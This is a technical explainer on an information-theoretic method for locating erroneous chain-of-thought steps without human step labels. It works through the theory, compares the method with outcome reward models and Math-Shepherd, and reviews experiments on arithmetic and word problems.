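# Jean-François Ton's information-theoretic analysis of chain-of-thought reasoning

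## The problem of finding a wrong step without step labels

A large language model working through a mathematics problem usually writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. When the answer is wrong, anyone who wants to repair the model needs to know which step failed, and the direct way to find out is to pay people to label each step. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024), by Jean-François Ton, Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq and Yang Liu, proposes a way to locate the failure without those labels. The method scores each step by its information gain, the average amount by which the step raises the log-probability of the correct final answer. A second language model, the supervisor model, supplies the probabilities.

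Ton and Taufiq, who contributed equally, worked at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Liu at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The preprint appeared in November 2024 with experiments on synthetic data, simple arithmetic and school word problems. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025 (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2025) added a test on PRM800K, a large set of solutions whose steps people had already labelled. All three had earlier co-written *Trustworthy LLMs* (2023), with Liu as first of nine authors. It surveys ways to evaluate language models and has "explainability and reasoning" as one of its seven categories.

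### Right answers from wrong steps

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to compute z = 2 × (x + y), where x = 12 and y = 13. A correct chain of thought first computes 12 + 13 = 25, then 2 × 25 = 50. Suppose a model instead writes "12 + 13 = 24, 2 × 24 = 50". Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel, so a grader who checks only the answer gives full marks. If the model writes "12 + 13 = 35, 2 × 35 = 70", the answer is wrong because of the addition, although the doubling is correct.

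Right answers with wrong steps are much more common on some tasks than others, and harder problems produce more of them. In their arithmetic experiment, Ton and colleagues found them in only 1.2% of samples. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and recorded separately whether the answer was right and which step contained the first false claim. They found 130 solutions with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer and at least one false step. About one in six right answers therefore came with a false step, and 22% of the flawed solutions still ended correctly. The corresponding share of flawed solutions was 49.5% in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over a supplied text, where a flawed step is one that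 departs from the text. Some of those models had relied on memorised facts that happened to agree with the expected answer. Others had made a mistake and then corrected it, which is much less worrying.

Models also draw on memory in mathematics. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions that jump to the correct answer from a derivation that does not lead there. In one experiment, the models had to give a final answer without any working, and the correct answer was fairly often among their top candidates, especially for problems where such jumps had occurred. Lucky guessing is a poor explanation for this, because the answers in one of the two test sets can be any integer from 0 to 999, and those in the other include algebraic expressions and intervals.

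### Step labels from people

A process reward model (PRM) scores individual reasoning steps, and originally learned to do this from human labels. The best-known set of such labels is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. Raters marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous), and stopped at the first incorrect step. To get more from each hour of labelling, the researchers mostly showed raters solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current PRM had scored highly, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

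The PRM trained on these labels chose better solutions than a model trained only on final answers. On recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen in training, its choice from 100 solutions was correct 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the other model. However, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had found that the two kinds of training gave similar final-answer accuracy on grade-school problems. It recommended process-based feedback, or an approximation of it, where the soundness of the reasoning itself matters.

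Step labels are usually criticized as expensive, but they are also hard to get right. In a pilot for the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators mark the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from the proof-checking software Lean, and notes that most step labels still come from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations.

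### Step scores from final answers

The cheaper methods start from problems with known answers, so a program can check a solution's final answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a verifier to judge whether a solution was correct. They generated many candidate solutions per problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. Later work calls this kind of verifier an outcome reward model (ORM).

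An ORM can also score an unfinished solution. Ton and colleagues take as their reference the version in *GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which samples many solutions from the model under study. It labels every step in a solution "correct" if the final answer is correct and "incorrect" otherwise, then trains a classifier to predict the label from the question and the steps so far. The classifier's output after a given step estimates the probability that this particular model, continuing from there, will reach the right answer. A sharp drop from one step to the next is taken as a sign that the later step is wrong. Training requires only questions, their correct answers, and the model's own solutions.

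*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scores steps without a classifier. It cuts a solution off after a step and has a "completer" model finish it N times. The soft score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer; the hard score is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight completions per step, or forty for a five-step solution, and processed roughly 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for the harder MATH set. They used the scores as labels for training a PRM, whereas Ton and colleagues use the soft score directly to detect bad steps. When a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the solutions, choosing among 256 of them with the trained Math-Shepherd PRM solved 47.0% of a MATH subset, against 45.3% with an ORM. That comparison measures how well the PRM picks out good solutions, which doesn't require locating the wrong step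 in a bad one.

### When failure is predictable early

ORMs and Math-Shepherd both estimate whether a model will succeed, which can differ from whether the latest step is correct. For example, a model might add perfectly but always get doubling wrong when the number is above 20. Given the problem above, it writes "12 + 13 = 25, 2 × 25 = 60", where only the second step is wrong.

An ORM trained on this model's solutions learns that small sums lead to right answers and large sums to wrong ones. Its predicted chance of success therefore drops sharply once "25" appears, even though the addition is correct. When the model then gets the doubling wrong, the score is already too low to drop much further. If the ORM can predict from x and y that the sum will be large, its score is low before the model writes anything, and no step stands out. Havrilla and colleagues had already noticed this problem,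 and their example is a model that nearly always fails at division. The ORM gives a division problem a low score before the first step and, in their words, tends to "hallucinate error steps".

Math-Shepherd has the same problem if the completer is the model under study. Every completion fails, whether it starts from the bare question or after the correct addition, so the score is zero throughout. A rule that flags low scores would then flag both steps, while a rule that flags drops in the score would flag neither. A better completer would help because it would turn 25 into 50, so the score would fall only after "60" appeared. But a better model may not exist, and Ton and colleagues left it out of their comparison to keep the conditions equal.

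Havrilla and colleagues tried to fix this with the stepwise ORM, which counts a step as good if at least one of eight sampled continuations succeeds. This corrects for a model that fails often but not always. Ton and colleagues set the method aside, saying it needs a larger and more capable model. But in *GLoRe*, the continuations come from the same student model, and the training uses no data from stronger ones. A narrower objection does hold, because a model that never gets the doubling right will fail in all eight continuations.

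Two rates describe how well a detector finds wrong steps, where a "positive" is a step flagged as wrong. The true positive rate is the share of wrong steps that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct steps that it flags. If 20 of 100 steps are wrong, a detector that flags 18 of them and 8 of the 80 correct steps has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. A detector that flags every step scores 100% on both, so a high true positive rate means little by itself. Lightman and colleagues use "false positive" differently, to mean a whole solution that gets the right answer by wrong reasoning. In their plain-language summary for the conference, Ton and colleagues single out false alarms on correct steps as the fault of existing methods.

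### Measuring what a step adds

They instead use information theory to measure how much a step helps someone predict the *correct* answer, regardless of how the model then uses that step. In the doubling example, "12 + 13 = 25" makes 50 easier to predict even though the model then writes 60.

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to an outcome. It is 0 for a certainty and becomes more negative as the outcome becomes less likely. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each doubling of the probability adds one bit. Entropy measures uncertainty before the outcome is known. It is the average of the negative log-probability over all possible outcomes:

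H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Conditional mutual information is the amount by which one more piece of evidence lowers that uncertainty, on average, for someone who already has the earlier evidence. For an answer Y, a first step A and a second step B, it is

I(Y; B | A) = H(Y | A) − H(Y | A, B)

where H(Y | A) is the entropy of Y that remains once A is known.

Suppose four answers, 46, 48, 50 and 52, are equally likely at first, so the entropy is 2 bits. The first step narrows the list to two equally likely answers, which leaves 1 bit. The second step names one of the two and is right nine times in ten. Anyone who knows this should give the named answer probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves about 0.47 bits, so the second step has contributed about 0.53 bits. It would have contributed nothing if it had named one of the two at random.

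The average change in the log-probability of the true answer is also 0.53. The log-probability starts at −1 (probability one half). In nine cases out of ten, the second step raises it by 0.85. In the tenth, the step names the wrong answer and lowers it by 2.32. With accurate probabilities, the average change can never be negative, but the change in a single case can be. Both the average and the single-case change matter for what Ton and colleagues do next.

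### An earlier score of the same kind

Prasad, Saha and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had already scored steps by information in *RECEVAL* (2023). They judged a reasoning chain by its correctness and informativeness. A step was correct if it followed from what came before and did not contradict it, which they tested mainly with models trained to recognise entailment and contradiction between sentences. A step was informative if it brought the answer closer. They measured this as the log-probability of the answer given the chain up to and including the step, minus the log-probability given only the earlier steps. The difference captures usable information, meaning the information that a predictor of limited ability can extract, rather than all the information present in principle. Their usual predictor was T5-large, a fairly small language model.

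ReCEval's formula is close to the one in Ton's paper, but Prasad and colleagues measure information about the answer the chain itself reaches, while Ton and colleagues use the correct answer. If the correct answer is 50 and the chain ends in 60, the step "2 × 25 = 60" is highly informative about 60 and adds nothing about 50, so a score based on the model's own answer gives the wrong step a high score. ReCEval therefore needs a separate correctness test. However, it can score a chain when nobody knows the correct answer, which information gain as Ton and colleagues define it cannot do.

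On chains with deliberately inserted faults, ReCEval's informativeness score detected irrelevant sentences well, with a rank correlation of 0.67 against 0.54 for the best earlier metric. It was weaker on human-marked arithmetic errors in GSM8K, at 0.32 against 0.44, though Prasad and colleagues note that they had not designed their metrics for arithmetic. Their results on human-written reference chains also bear directly on Ton's approach. Only 72.7% of these chains showed a positive gain at every step, rising to 92.0% when steps were pooled in runs of three. So more than a quarter of good chains contained a step that did not immediately help the predictor, and a detector that treats zero gain as a sign of error would have flagged it.

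Ton and colleagues do not cite ReCEval, but their 2025 revision cites the 2022 paper by Kawin Ethayarajh, Yejin Choi and Swabha Swayamdipta from which ReCEval takes its method of measuring usable information for individual examples.

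## The theory: why a failed step should add no information

Ton and colleagues derive their score from a formal description of reasoning as a series of operations on a growing text. They start from a 2023 framework by Javier González and Aditya Nori, which treats a language model as an abstract machine that executes instructions written in ordinary language.

### States and tasks

In this framework, a prompt has two parts. The initial state, X₀, is the information given, and the task, λ, is what the model should do with it. An update rule, Λ, applies the task to the state and returns a new state, X₁ = Λ(X₀, λ). Each state contains everything in the state before it. The correct final answer, Y, is the part of the last state that answers the question.

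In the conference version, the earlier doubling problem is z = 2(u + v). With u = 12 and v = 13, the initial state contains only those two values. The first task, λ₁, is addition, which produces a state X₁ that also contains u + v = 25. The second task, λ₂, is doubling, which produces a state X₂ that also contains 2(u + v) = 50, so Y = 50.

The composite task λ₁ ∘ λ₂ means "add, then double", read from left to right. An update rule is compositionally consistent if carrying out the composite gives the same result as carrying out its parts in turn:

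Λ(X₀, λ₁ ∘ λ₂) = Λ(Λ(X₀, λ₁), λ₂)

Some questions have several acceptable answers, so the two sides need only be equal in distribution, meaning that both routes produce each answer equally often.

Primitive tasks are the basic operations that make up all other tasks, much as basis vectors generate a vector space. Every task must break down into a unique set of primitive tasks, although their order can vary. For example, doubling u and v first and then adding also gives 50, and uses the same two operations. The example only fits the definition if doubling is a separate operation from adding a number to itself. Otherwise addition alone could compute z, and the set would not be unique.

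The span of a set of tasks is everything that can be composed from them, with repetition allowed. A task outside the span is unidentifiable in that set. If a model's training data contains only addition and doubling, then 4(u + v) is in the span and the square root of u + v is not. Unidentifiability means the model lacks a skill, so it doesn't cover a model that has learned addition but sometimes drops a digit. Whether a task is identifiable can also depend on the input, since a model may add two-digit numbers reliably and fail on ten-digit ones. Ton and colleagues say the definition can be extended to such cases by specifying which initial states it applies to.

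### Two assumptions and a theorem

Assumption 3.1 is about reasoning paths that split. Take two tasks that share their first k − 1 operations and then diverge, because step k of one needs an operation that cannot be composed from those of the other. Call the states on the first path Xᵢ and those on the second X′ⱼ. The assumption is that

Xᵢ ⊥ X′ⱼ | Xₖ₋₁ for all i, j ≥ k

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words, someone who already has the last shared state learns nothing about one path by reading the other. Suppose the correct next step is to double 25, and a model reverses the digits instead and writes 52. On this assumption, the 52 is no help in predicting 50 to a reader who already has the 25.

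Assumption 3.2 is about what a model does when it lacks a skill. Let Λᴹ be the model's own update rule, and Γᴹ the primitive tasks in its training data. The assumption is that Λᴹ is compositionally consistent and that, for every initial state and every task λ, there is some task λ* in the span of Γᴹ with

Λᴹ(X₀, λ) = Λ(X₀, λ*)

again in distribution. The model always correctly executes something it has learned, even if the prompt asked for something else. A model that never learned doubling might add 2, or copy the number. Since λ* can be different for different inputs, this also allows for a model that misreads an instruction or breaks a problem down badly.

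Theorem 3.3 combines the two. Let Xⱼᴹ be the model's state after step j, and let λₖ be the first operation in the correct solution that is unidentifiable in Γᴹ. Then

Y ⊥ Xⱼᴹ | Xⱼ₋₁ᴹ for all j ≥ k

From the first missing skill onwards, no step tells a reader anything about the correct answer that the text before it did not.

By Assumption 3.2, the model's output is the same as a correct run of λ*, which consists entirely of learned operations. Because λₖ is unlearned, λ* cannot contain it, so the model's path must leave the correct one at step k or earlier. By Assumption 3.1, the two paths then form a fork, with the correct answer Y at the end of one branch and the model's later states along the other. The only connection between Y and Xⱼᴹ runs back through the fork and passes through Xⱼ₋₁ᴹ, so once Xⱼ₋₁ᴹ is known, Xⱼᴹ adds no information about Y.

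### What zero gain does and does not imply

By the theorem, an unidentifiable step implies zero information gain at that step and every later one. A positive gain at step j therefore rules out a missing skill at step j or before. The converse does not hold, so a step with zero gain may still be correct. If a model writes "12 + 13 = 25" and then "13 + 12 = 25", the second line is correct but adds no information.

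The detector flags steps whose gain is low, so it relies on the converse. In their summary for the conference, Ton and colleagues write that a step's failure to add meaningful information "signals an error". That would follow from their initial intuition that every correct step adds information. But neither formal assumption includes this intuition, so treating low gain as a sign of error is a heuristic. It probably works best on short solutions where every line is needed, and less well on long ones. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked a related quantity, the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, through solutions to competition mathematics problems. They found long stretches without progress as well as sharp drops.

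The theorem also locates only the first missing skill. In the earlier solution "12 + 13 = 35, 2 × 35 = 70", from a model that cannot add, the doubling is correct. But the theorem assigns zero gain to both steps, so a detector that flags zero gain would wrongly flag the second.

### From independence to a score

To turn the theorem into a measurement, Ton and colleagues use conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when the independence in the theorem holds. Proposition 3.4 expresses it as a difference between two averages:

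E[log p(Y | Xⱼᴹ)] − E[log p(Y | Xⱼ₋₁ᴹ)] = I(Y; Xⱼᴹ | Xⱼ₋₁ᴹ) ≥ 0

Here E is the average over problems and solutions. The average of log p(Y | Xⱼᴹ) is, by definition, the negative of the entropy H(Y | Xⱼᴹ), so the left-hand side equals

H(Y | Xⱼ₋₁ᴹ) − H(Y | Xⱼᴹ)

Because each state contains the previous one, H(Y | Xⱼᴹ) equals H(Y | Xⱼ₋₁ᴹ, Xⱼᴹ). Substituting this gives the definition of conditional mutual information, which is never negative.

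The proof depends on each state including all the earlier steps. If the supervisor model received only the latest line of a solution, a new step could remove useful information from its input, and the difference could be negative even with perfect probabilities.

The sample-wise information gain is the same difference for one step of one solution, without the average.

### Training the supervisor model

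The true probabilities p(Y | Xⱼᴹ) are unknown, so the supervisor model has to estimate them. To train it, Ton and colleagues take solutions written by the model under study, truncate them after each step, and append the correct answer to each truncated version. One of their samples asks for 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y, where x = 51290 and y = 90718. The model's three-line solution produces four training examples: the question alone, and the question followed by the first one, two or three lines. Each example ends with a separator and 335306, the correct value of 3x + 2y, even though the model wrote 335206.

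Training adjusts the supervisor to minimise its cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability it gives to the correct answer. The information gain of a step is therefore the loss before the step minus the loss after it, measured on solutions kept out of training.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, so an answer such as 335306 may be several tokens long. For an answer with m tokens, the supervisor assigns a probability to each token given the solution so far and the earlier tokens of the correct answer. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities divided by m. Dividing by m stops long answers from dominating the average, but it also changes the unit. If all the answers have the same number of tokens, the result is the mutual information divided by that number, and if the lengths vary, it is a weighted version of the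 mutual information.

Suppose the answer is a single token, and the supervisor assigns it a probability of 0.05 from the question alone, then 0.20, 0.60 and 0.30 after the first, second and third steps.

| Text the supervisor has read | Probability of the correct answer | Sample-wise information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.05 | – |
| Question and step 1 | 0.20 | +2.00 |
| Question and steps 1–2 | 0.60 | +1.58 |
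| Question and steps 1–3 | 0.30 | −1.00 |

Step 1 has the largest gain because the score depends on ratios, and step 1 multiplies the probability by four while step 2 multiplies it by three. In absolute terms, step 2 raises the probability by more. Step 3 halves it, which makes the gain negative, so a detector with its threshold at zero would flag only that step. The gains add up to 2.58 bits, the logarithm of 0.30/0.05, so the supervisor still gives the answer a higher probability after the whole solution than after the question alone. If the answer had four tokens and the same overall probabilities, each gain would be a quarter as large.

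The method needs a set of problems with known correct answers, solutions already divided into steps, and enough computing power to fine-tune the supervisor. Ton and colleagues suggest that showing a model examples in its prompt might eventually replace the fine-tuning. Someone also has to sort the steps by type of operation to conclude that a model is bad at multiplication, rather than that a certain line is suspect. In word problems, where operations come in no fixed order, the gain for addition is the average change in log-probability across whichever step does the adding. ORMs and Math-Shepherd need the same sorting to support such conclusions.

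Sorting reasoning steps by type is easy in arithmetic and harder elsewhere. Ton and colleagues suggest "stack", "unstack" and "move" as the primitive tasks of Blocks World, a classic planning puzzle. They suggest causal, temporal and spatial reasoning as categories for common-sense questions. They leave open whether their assumptions hold in either setting.

### When the question already fixes the answer

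In arithmetic, the question determines the answer. Once u = 12 and v = 13 are given, 2(u + v) can only be 50, so H(Y | X₀) = 0. No later step can reduce an uncertainty that is already zero, so the exact mutual information is zero at every step, right or wrong. The conclusion of Theorem 3.3 is then true but useless for finding errors, because it also holds for correct steps. The exact mutual information can be positive only if the answer depends on something outside the question, such as a fact the model looks up along the way.

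On such problems, the supervisor measures usable information. Xu et al. (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this quantity and show that computation can create it, whereas the data processing inequality means that processing data cannot increase its ordinary mutual information with another variable. For example, writing down "12 + 13 = 25" makes 50 much easier to predict for a model that struggles to add and double in one go, but adds nothing for a perfect calculator.

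*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) illustrates the difference with encryption. An encrypted text still contains all its information, but a model that cannot decrypt it cannot use any. For a predictor with unlimited computing power, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an ideal reader of a chain of thought from a practical one that may extract less from it.

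The measured gain therefore depends on the supervisor as well as on the step. A supervisor that can solve the problem from the question alone gives 50 a probability near 1 at the start, so no correct step can raise it much. A very weak supervisor might be unable to use 25 to predict 50, in which case the gain stays near zero until the answer itself appears. The method works when the supervisor cannot solve the problem unaided but can use correct intermediate results. Gains from different supervisors are thus not directly comparable, and a stronger supervisor is not always a better detector.

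Theorem 3.3 does not automatically apply to usable information. It would need a different version of Assumption 3.1, in which the supervisor cannot extract anything helpful from the steps after a failure. Whether that is true depends on the kind of error and on what the supervisor has learned.

### Wrong steps that remain informative

The sample with x = 51290 is a good test. The model gets only the first step wrong, writing 3x = 153770 instead of 153870. It then correctly computes 2y = 181436 and correctly adds its two results to get 335206.

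A supervisor that finds it hard to multiply large numbers would still benefit from reading 153770, because only one of its six digits is wrong and it puts the final answer within 100 of the right value. The gain at step 1 could easily be positive. By step 3, a supervisor that has learned to copy the last line will move its probability from 335306 to 335206, so the negative gain will fall on an addition that the model did correctly. Theorem 3.3 does not rule this out, because it concerns skills the model never learned, and one multiplication error does not show that the model never learned to multiply.

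Consistent errors are a more serious problem. Imagine a model that always gives 3x as 100 less than it should be. Anyone who knows this can add the 100 back, so the error destroys no information. In general, if r is a rule that turns each correct result B into a different wrong one, then for any earlier text A

H(Y | A, r(B)) = H(Y | A, B)

and the wrong step is exactly as informative as the correct one. A supervisor with limited ability also has to be able to undo the rule, which is easy for "subtract 100" and hopeless for good encryption. Since Ton and colleagues train the supervisor on solutions from the very model under study, it has every opportunity to learn simple rules of this kind. A model that makes the same mistake every time, which is just the sort of failure a developer would want to find, could therefore be harder to catch than one that makes random mistakes.

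Errors that cancel are another exception. In the solution "12 + 13 = 24, 2 × 24 = 50", the second step is false but states the correct answer, which will normally raise the supervisor's probability for 50. In an appendix, Ton and colleagues say they expect zero information gain at an incorrect step even when the final answer is correct. They are more cautious in their closing discussion, where they say that a lucky answer can distort the sample-wise score but should have little effect on the average for a type of operation.

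### Why measured averages can be negative

Proposition 3.4 rules out a negative average gain, yet Ton and colleagues report negative averages in their synthetic experiment, mainly because they average only over solutions with a wrong final answer. In the earlier example, where the second step named the right one of two remaining answers nine times in ten, the average gain was +0.53 bits, but over the wrong cases alone it is −2.32 bits. The proposition applies to the full mixture of right and wrong solutions, and selecting only the failures breaks its conditions.

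The supervisor's probabilities can also be inaccurate. Suppose that in the same example it gives the named answer a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.9. Its rare failures then lower the average over all cases to about −0.33 bits, although the step is as informative as before. A negative value can thus come from a misleading step, the choice of solutions, or an overconfident supervisor.

### Backtracking and self-correction

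Many current models try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. A solution that recovers this way provides new information about the correct answer after the error, which seems to contradict the theory. In an appendix on non-linear reasoning, Ton and colleagues respond that Assumption 3.1 covers only steps that the problem requires and the model cannot produce with any combination of its learned operations. A model that writes "12 + 13 = 35" and then corrects the sum to 25 can add, so the assumption does not apply to its first attempt.

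This answers the objection by narrowing the theorem. For an error that the model could have avoided, the theory no longer predicts zero gain at the wrong step or at later steps. The supervisor's confidence may well fall at "35" and recover at "25", but only an experiment can show how reliably that happens. A correct check, such as "50 ÷ 2 = 25, as expected", also falls outside the assumption because it is not necessary for reaching the answer, so its gain may be close to zero even though nothing is wrong with it.

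## The paper's four experiments

Ton and colleagues tested information gain in four experiments. In two of them, a simulation with lists of numbers and a set of school word problems, they inserted the errors. The other two use mistakes that language models made on their own. One covers arithmetic by Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, and the other covers the human-labelled solutions in PRM800K. The supervisor was a version of Llama-3-8B for the arithmetic and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for the other three experiments. Because the supervisors and the kinds of answer differ, gains are not comparable across experiments.

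### Simulated models with one faulty step

A program, not a language model, wrote the solutions in the first experiment. It took five random integers, applied five operations in a fixed order, and printed the list after each one. For example, if the list is 83, 48, 14, 98, 25, the first operation swaps neighbouring numbers to give 48, 83, 98, 14, 25. The second replaces the first three numbers with their running totals and swaps the last two, giving 48, 131, 229, 25, 14. The third reverses the first three numbers and replaces the last with the sum of the final two. The fourth sorts the list and multiplies pairs of numbers, and the fifth takes differences. The correct answer is the final list, here 1403, 5725, 2304, 2075, 1872.

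Five simulated models each had one faulty step. The first model sometimes failed at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on, while the program carried out the other four steps correctly. A failure at step 1, 4 or 5 shuffled the list at random. A failure at step 2 or 3 added a random number between 10 and 99 to every entry. Four of the models failed on a random half of the problems. The third failed exactly when a particular number in the output of step 2 was above 150, so anyone reading that output could predict the failure.

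Ton and colleagues trained a separate GPT-2 supervisor for each simulated model. The average gains on solutions with a wrong final answer were as follows.

| Simulated model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at step 1 | −0.014 | 0.010 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Fails at step 2 | 0.013 | −0.010 | −0.004 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Fails at step 3 | 0.013 | 0.27 | −0.002 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
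| Fails at step 4 | 0.021 | 0.27 | 0.059 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| Fails at step 5 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.033 | 0.083 | −0.002 |

In every row, the gain is positive until the faulty step and slightly negative there, so the first negative average marks the faulty step for all five models. But the gain varies greatly among correct steps. A correct first step, which only rearranges the numbers, gains between 0.013 and 0.021, while a correct second step gains 0.19 or more. In the top row, step 2 gains 0.010, nearly as much as a correct first step in other rows, even though the model has already failed. A small positive gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the operation normally contributes.

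The two baselines also found the faulty step in most of the other simulated models. For the model that fails at step 4, for example, the ORM's average predicted chance of success was 0.47 after step 3 and practically zero after step 4. Both baselines failed on the third model, which Ton and colleagues designed to expose their weakness. The ORM's prediction dropped to practically zero after step 2, one step too early. Math-Shepherd's score was zero throughout, because no completion could succeed.

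For this third model, Ton and colleagues also tried to classify the individual steps, flagging any step whose score fell below a threshold. Information gain had an accuracy of 0.96, a true positive rate of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.06. The ORM caught as many wrong steps, but its false positive rate was 0.54 and its accuracy 0.77. Math-Shepherd flagged every step, so its false positive rate was 1.0 and its accuracy 0.60. Each method used the threshold that worked best on held-out data, and choosing that threshold requires knowing which steps are wrong. This is already known in a simulation, but on real solutions someone would have to label some steps.

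Math-Shepherd flagged every step and was right 60% of the time, so the test must have counted 60% of the steps as wrong. In a five-step solution that fails at step 3, steps 3, 4 and 5 therefore all count as wrong, although the program performed the last two operations correctly on a faulty list. This definition suits the theorem, which predicts zero gain from the first failure onwards. If steps 4 and 5 counted as correct, the false positive rate would rise from 0.06 to about 0.5 for information gain, and to about 0.76 for the ORM. Information gain would still have the advantage of raising its first alarm at the right step. The planted errors are random, so the simulation does not test the consistent errors that a supervisor could learn to undo.

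### Arithmetic with Llama-3-8B

The second experiment examined errors the model made on its own. Ton and colleagues drew x and y at random from the integers below 100,000 and asked Llama-3-8B to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. The prompt began with two worked examples, both with two-digit values. The model got the first step right 80% of the time, the second 98% and the third 42%. Most wrong answers occurred when one of x and y was large and the other small.

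The supervisor was another copy of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For Math-Shepherd, the model under study completed each truncated solution ten times. The table gives each method's average score at each step, followed by its results in classifying individual steps. The ORM's accuracy and true positive rate come from the 2024 preprint.

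| Measure | Information gain | ORM | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score at 3x | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.068 |
| Average score at 2y | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.059 |
| Average score at 3x + 2y | 0.027 | 0.24 | 0.00069 |
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| True positive rate | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| False positive rate | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for this kind of loss, a gain of 0.67 means the supervisor's typical probability for each token of the correct answer nearly doubles. A gain of 0.027 raises it by less than 3%. The averages therefore point clearly to the third step. The ORM's average does not change, probably because the classifier can already predict from x and y whether the model will fail. Math-Shepherd's score falls at step 3, but it is so low beforehand that the method also flags most of the correct steps.

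However, a higher average gain does not mean that the model is more accurate at that step. Llama-3-8B is much better at computing 2y than 3x, but the average gain for 2y is little more than a third of that for 3x. One plausible reason is that 3x comes first and usually makes up more of the sum, so it does more to determine the answer's leading digits. A developer who used the gains to measure skill would wrongly conclude that the model is worse at doubling than at tripling.

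On individual solutions, information gain rarely flagged a correct step, but it missed about half of the wrong ones. The ORM missed 90% of them. Ton and colleagues write that both baselines often wrongly flag steps 1 and 2, "as evidenced by their high false positive rates". Math-Shepherd's rate is high, at 0.86, but the ORM's is only 0.07. The ORM's main weakness here is that it hardly flags any steps.

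For all three methods, the accuracy and the two rates imply that roughly 46% of the classified steps were wrong. The step accuracies give the same share if the test covered only solutions with a wrong final answer and counted the third step as wrong in all of them. In that case, about a third of these solutions already contained a wrong multiplication, so the addition that followed may have been correct. One example is the solution in the previous section that miscalculated 3x as 153770 and then added correctly.

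It also follows that always blaming the last line of a wrong solution, without reading it, would have been right about nearly 87% of the steps. This simple rule would have caught almost three-quarters of the wrong steps, with no false alarms. Information gain does worse on all three measures. The rule is useless for finding out why a solution failed, but its success means that the accuracy of 0.76 is weak evidence that information gain can find errors wherever they occur.

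### Right answers with a wrong step

In only 1.2% of the arithmetic samples did the model make a wrong step and still reach the right answer. It got at least one of the two multiplications wrong in about a fifth of all samples, so roughly 6% of the solutions with a wrong multiplication ended correctly. A model can do this if it works out the final value partly from the question rather than from the numbers it has just written.

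A method that examines steps should have its clearest advantage over one trained on outcomes on such solutions, but three of the four experiments do not test this. The arithmetic results cover only solutions with wrong final answers, the simulation produced no lucky answers, and every word-problem solution with a planted error also ends in a wrong answer. Ton and colleagues argue that lucky answers are too rare in their data to affect the results much. That is fair for their own figures, but the method's performance on tasks where lucky answers are common remains unknown.

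### Word problems with planted multiplication errors

The third experiment used GSM8K, where solutions contain sentences as well as arithmetic. GPT-4 first wrote correct solutions and labelled each step as addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It then rewrote every solution containing a multiplication so that the multiplication was wrong, which made the final answer wrong too. In one problem, Julie has read 12 pages of a 120-page book on one day and twice as many on the next, and wants to read half of the remaining pages. The rewritten solution begins with "12 * 2 = 46" and ends with 31 pages instead of the correct 42.

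Ton and colleagues then filtered the data so that every wrong solution contained both multiplication and subtraction, and no correct solution contained either. All the subtractions were correct, but a classifier trained on final answers could not learn this because subtraction appeared only in wrong solutions. The filter was also supposed to exclude solutions that combined multiplication, subtraction and addition, although the printed solution to Julie's problem uses all three. They left Math-Shepherd out of this test because every completion of the relevant problems would fail.

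With a GPT-2 supervisor, the average gain was 0.99 for addition, 0.026 for multiplication, 1.05 for division and 1.06 for subtraction. The ORM's average predicted chance of success was 0.46 for addition and 0.38 for division, but only 0.024 for multiplication and 0.013 for subtraction. Information gain was therefore low only for multiplication, the faulty operation, while the ORM rated subtraction even lower than multiplication, although subtraction was not faulty. This is the paper's strongest result for identifying a faulty type of operation across many solutions, but the filter made the misleading association between subtraction and failure far stronger than it would usually be.

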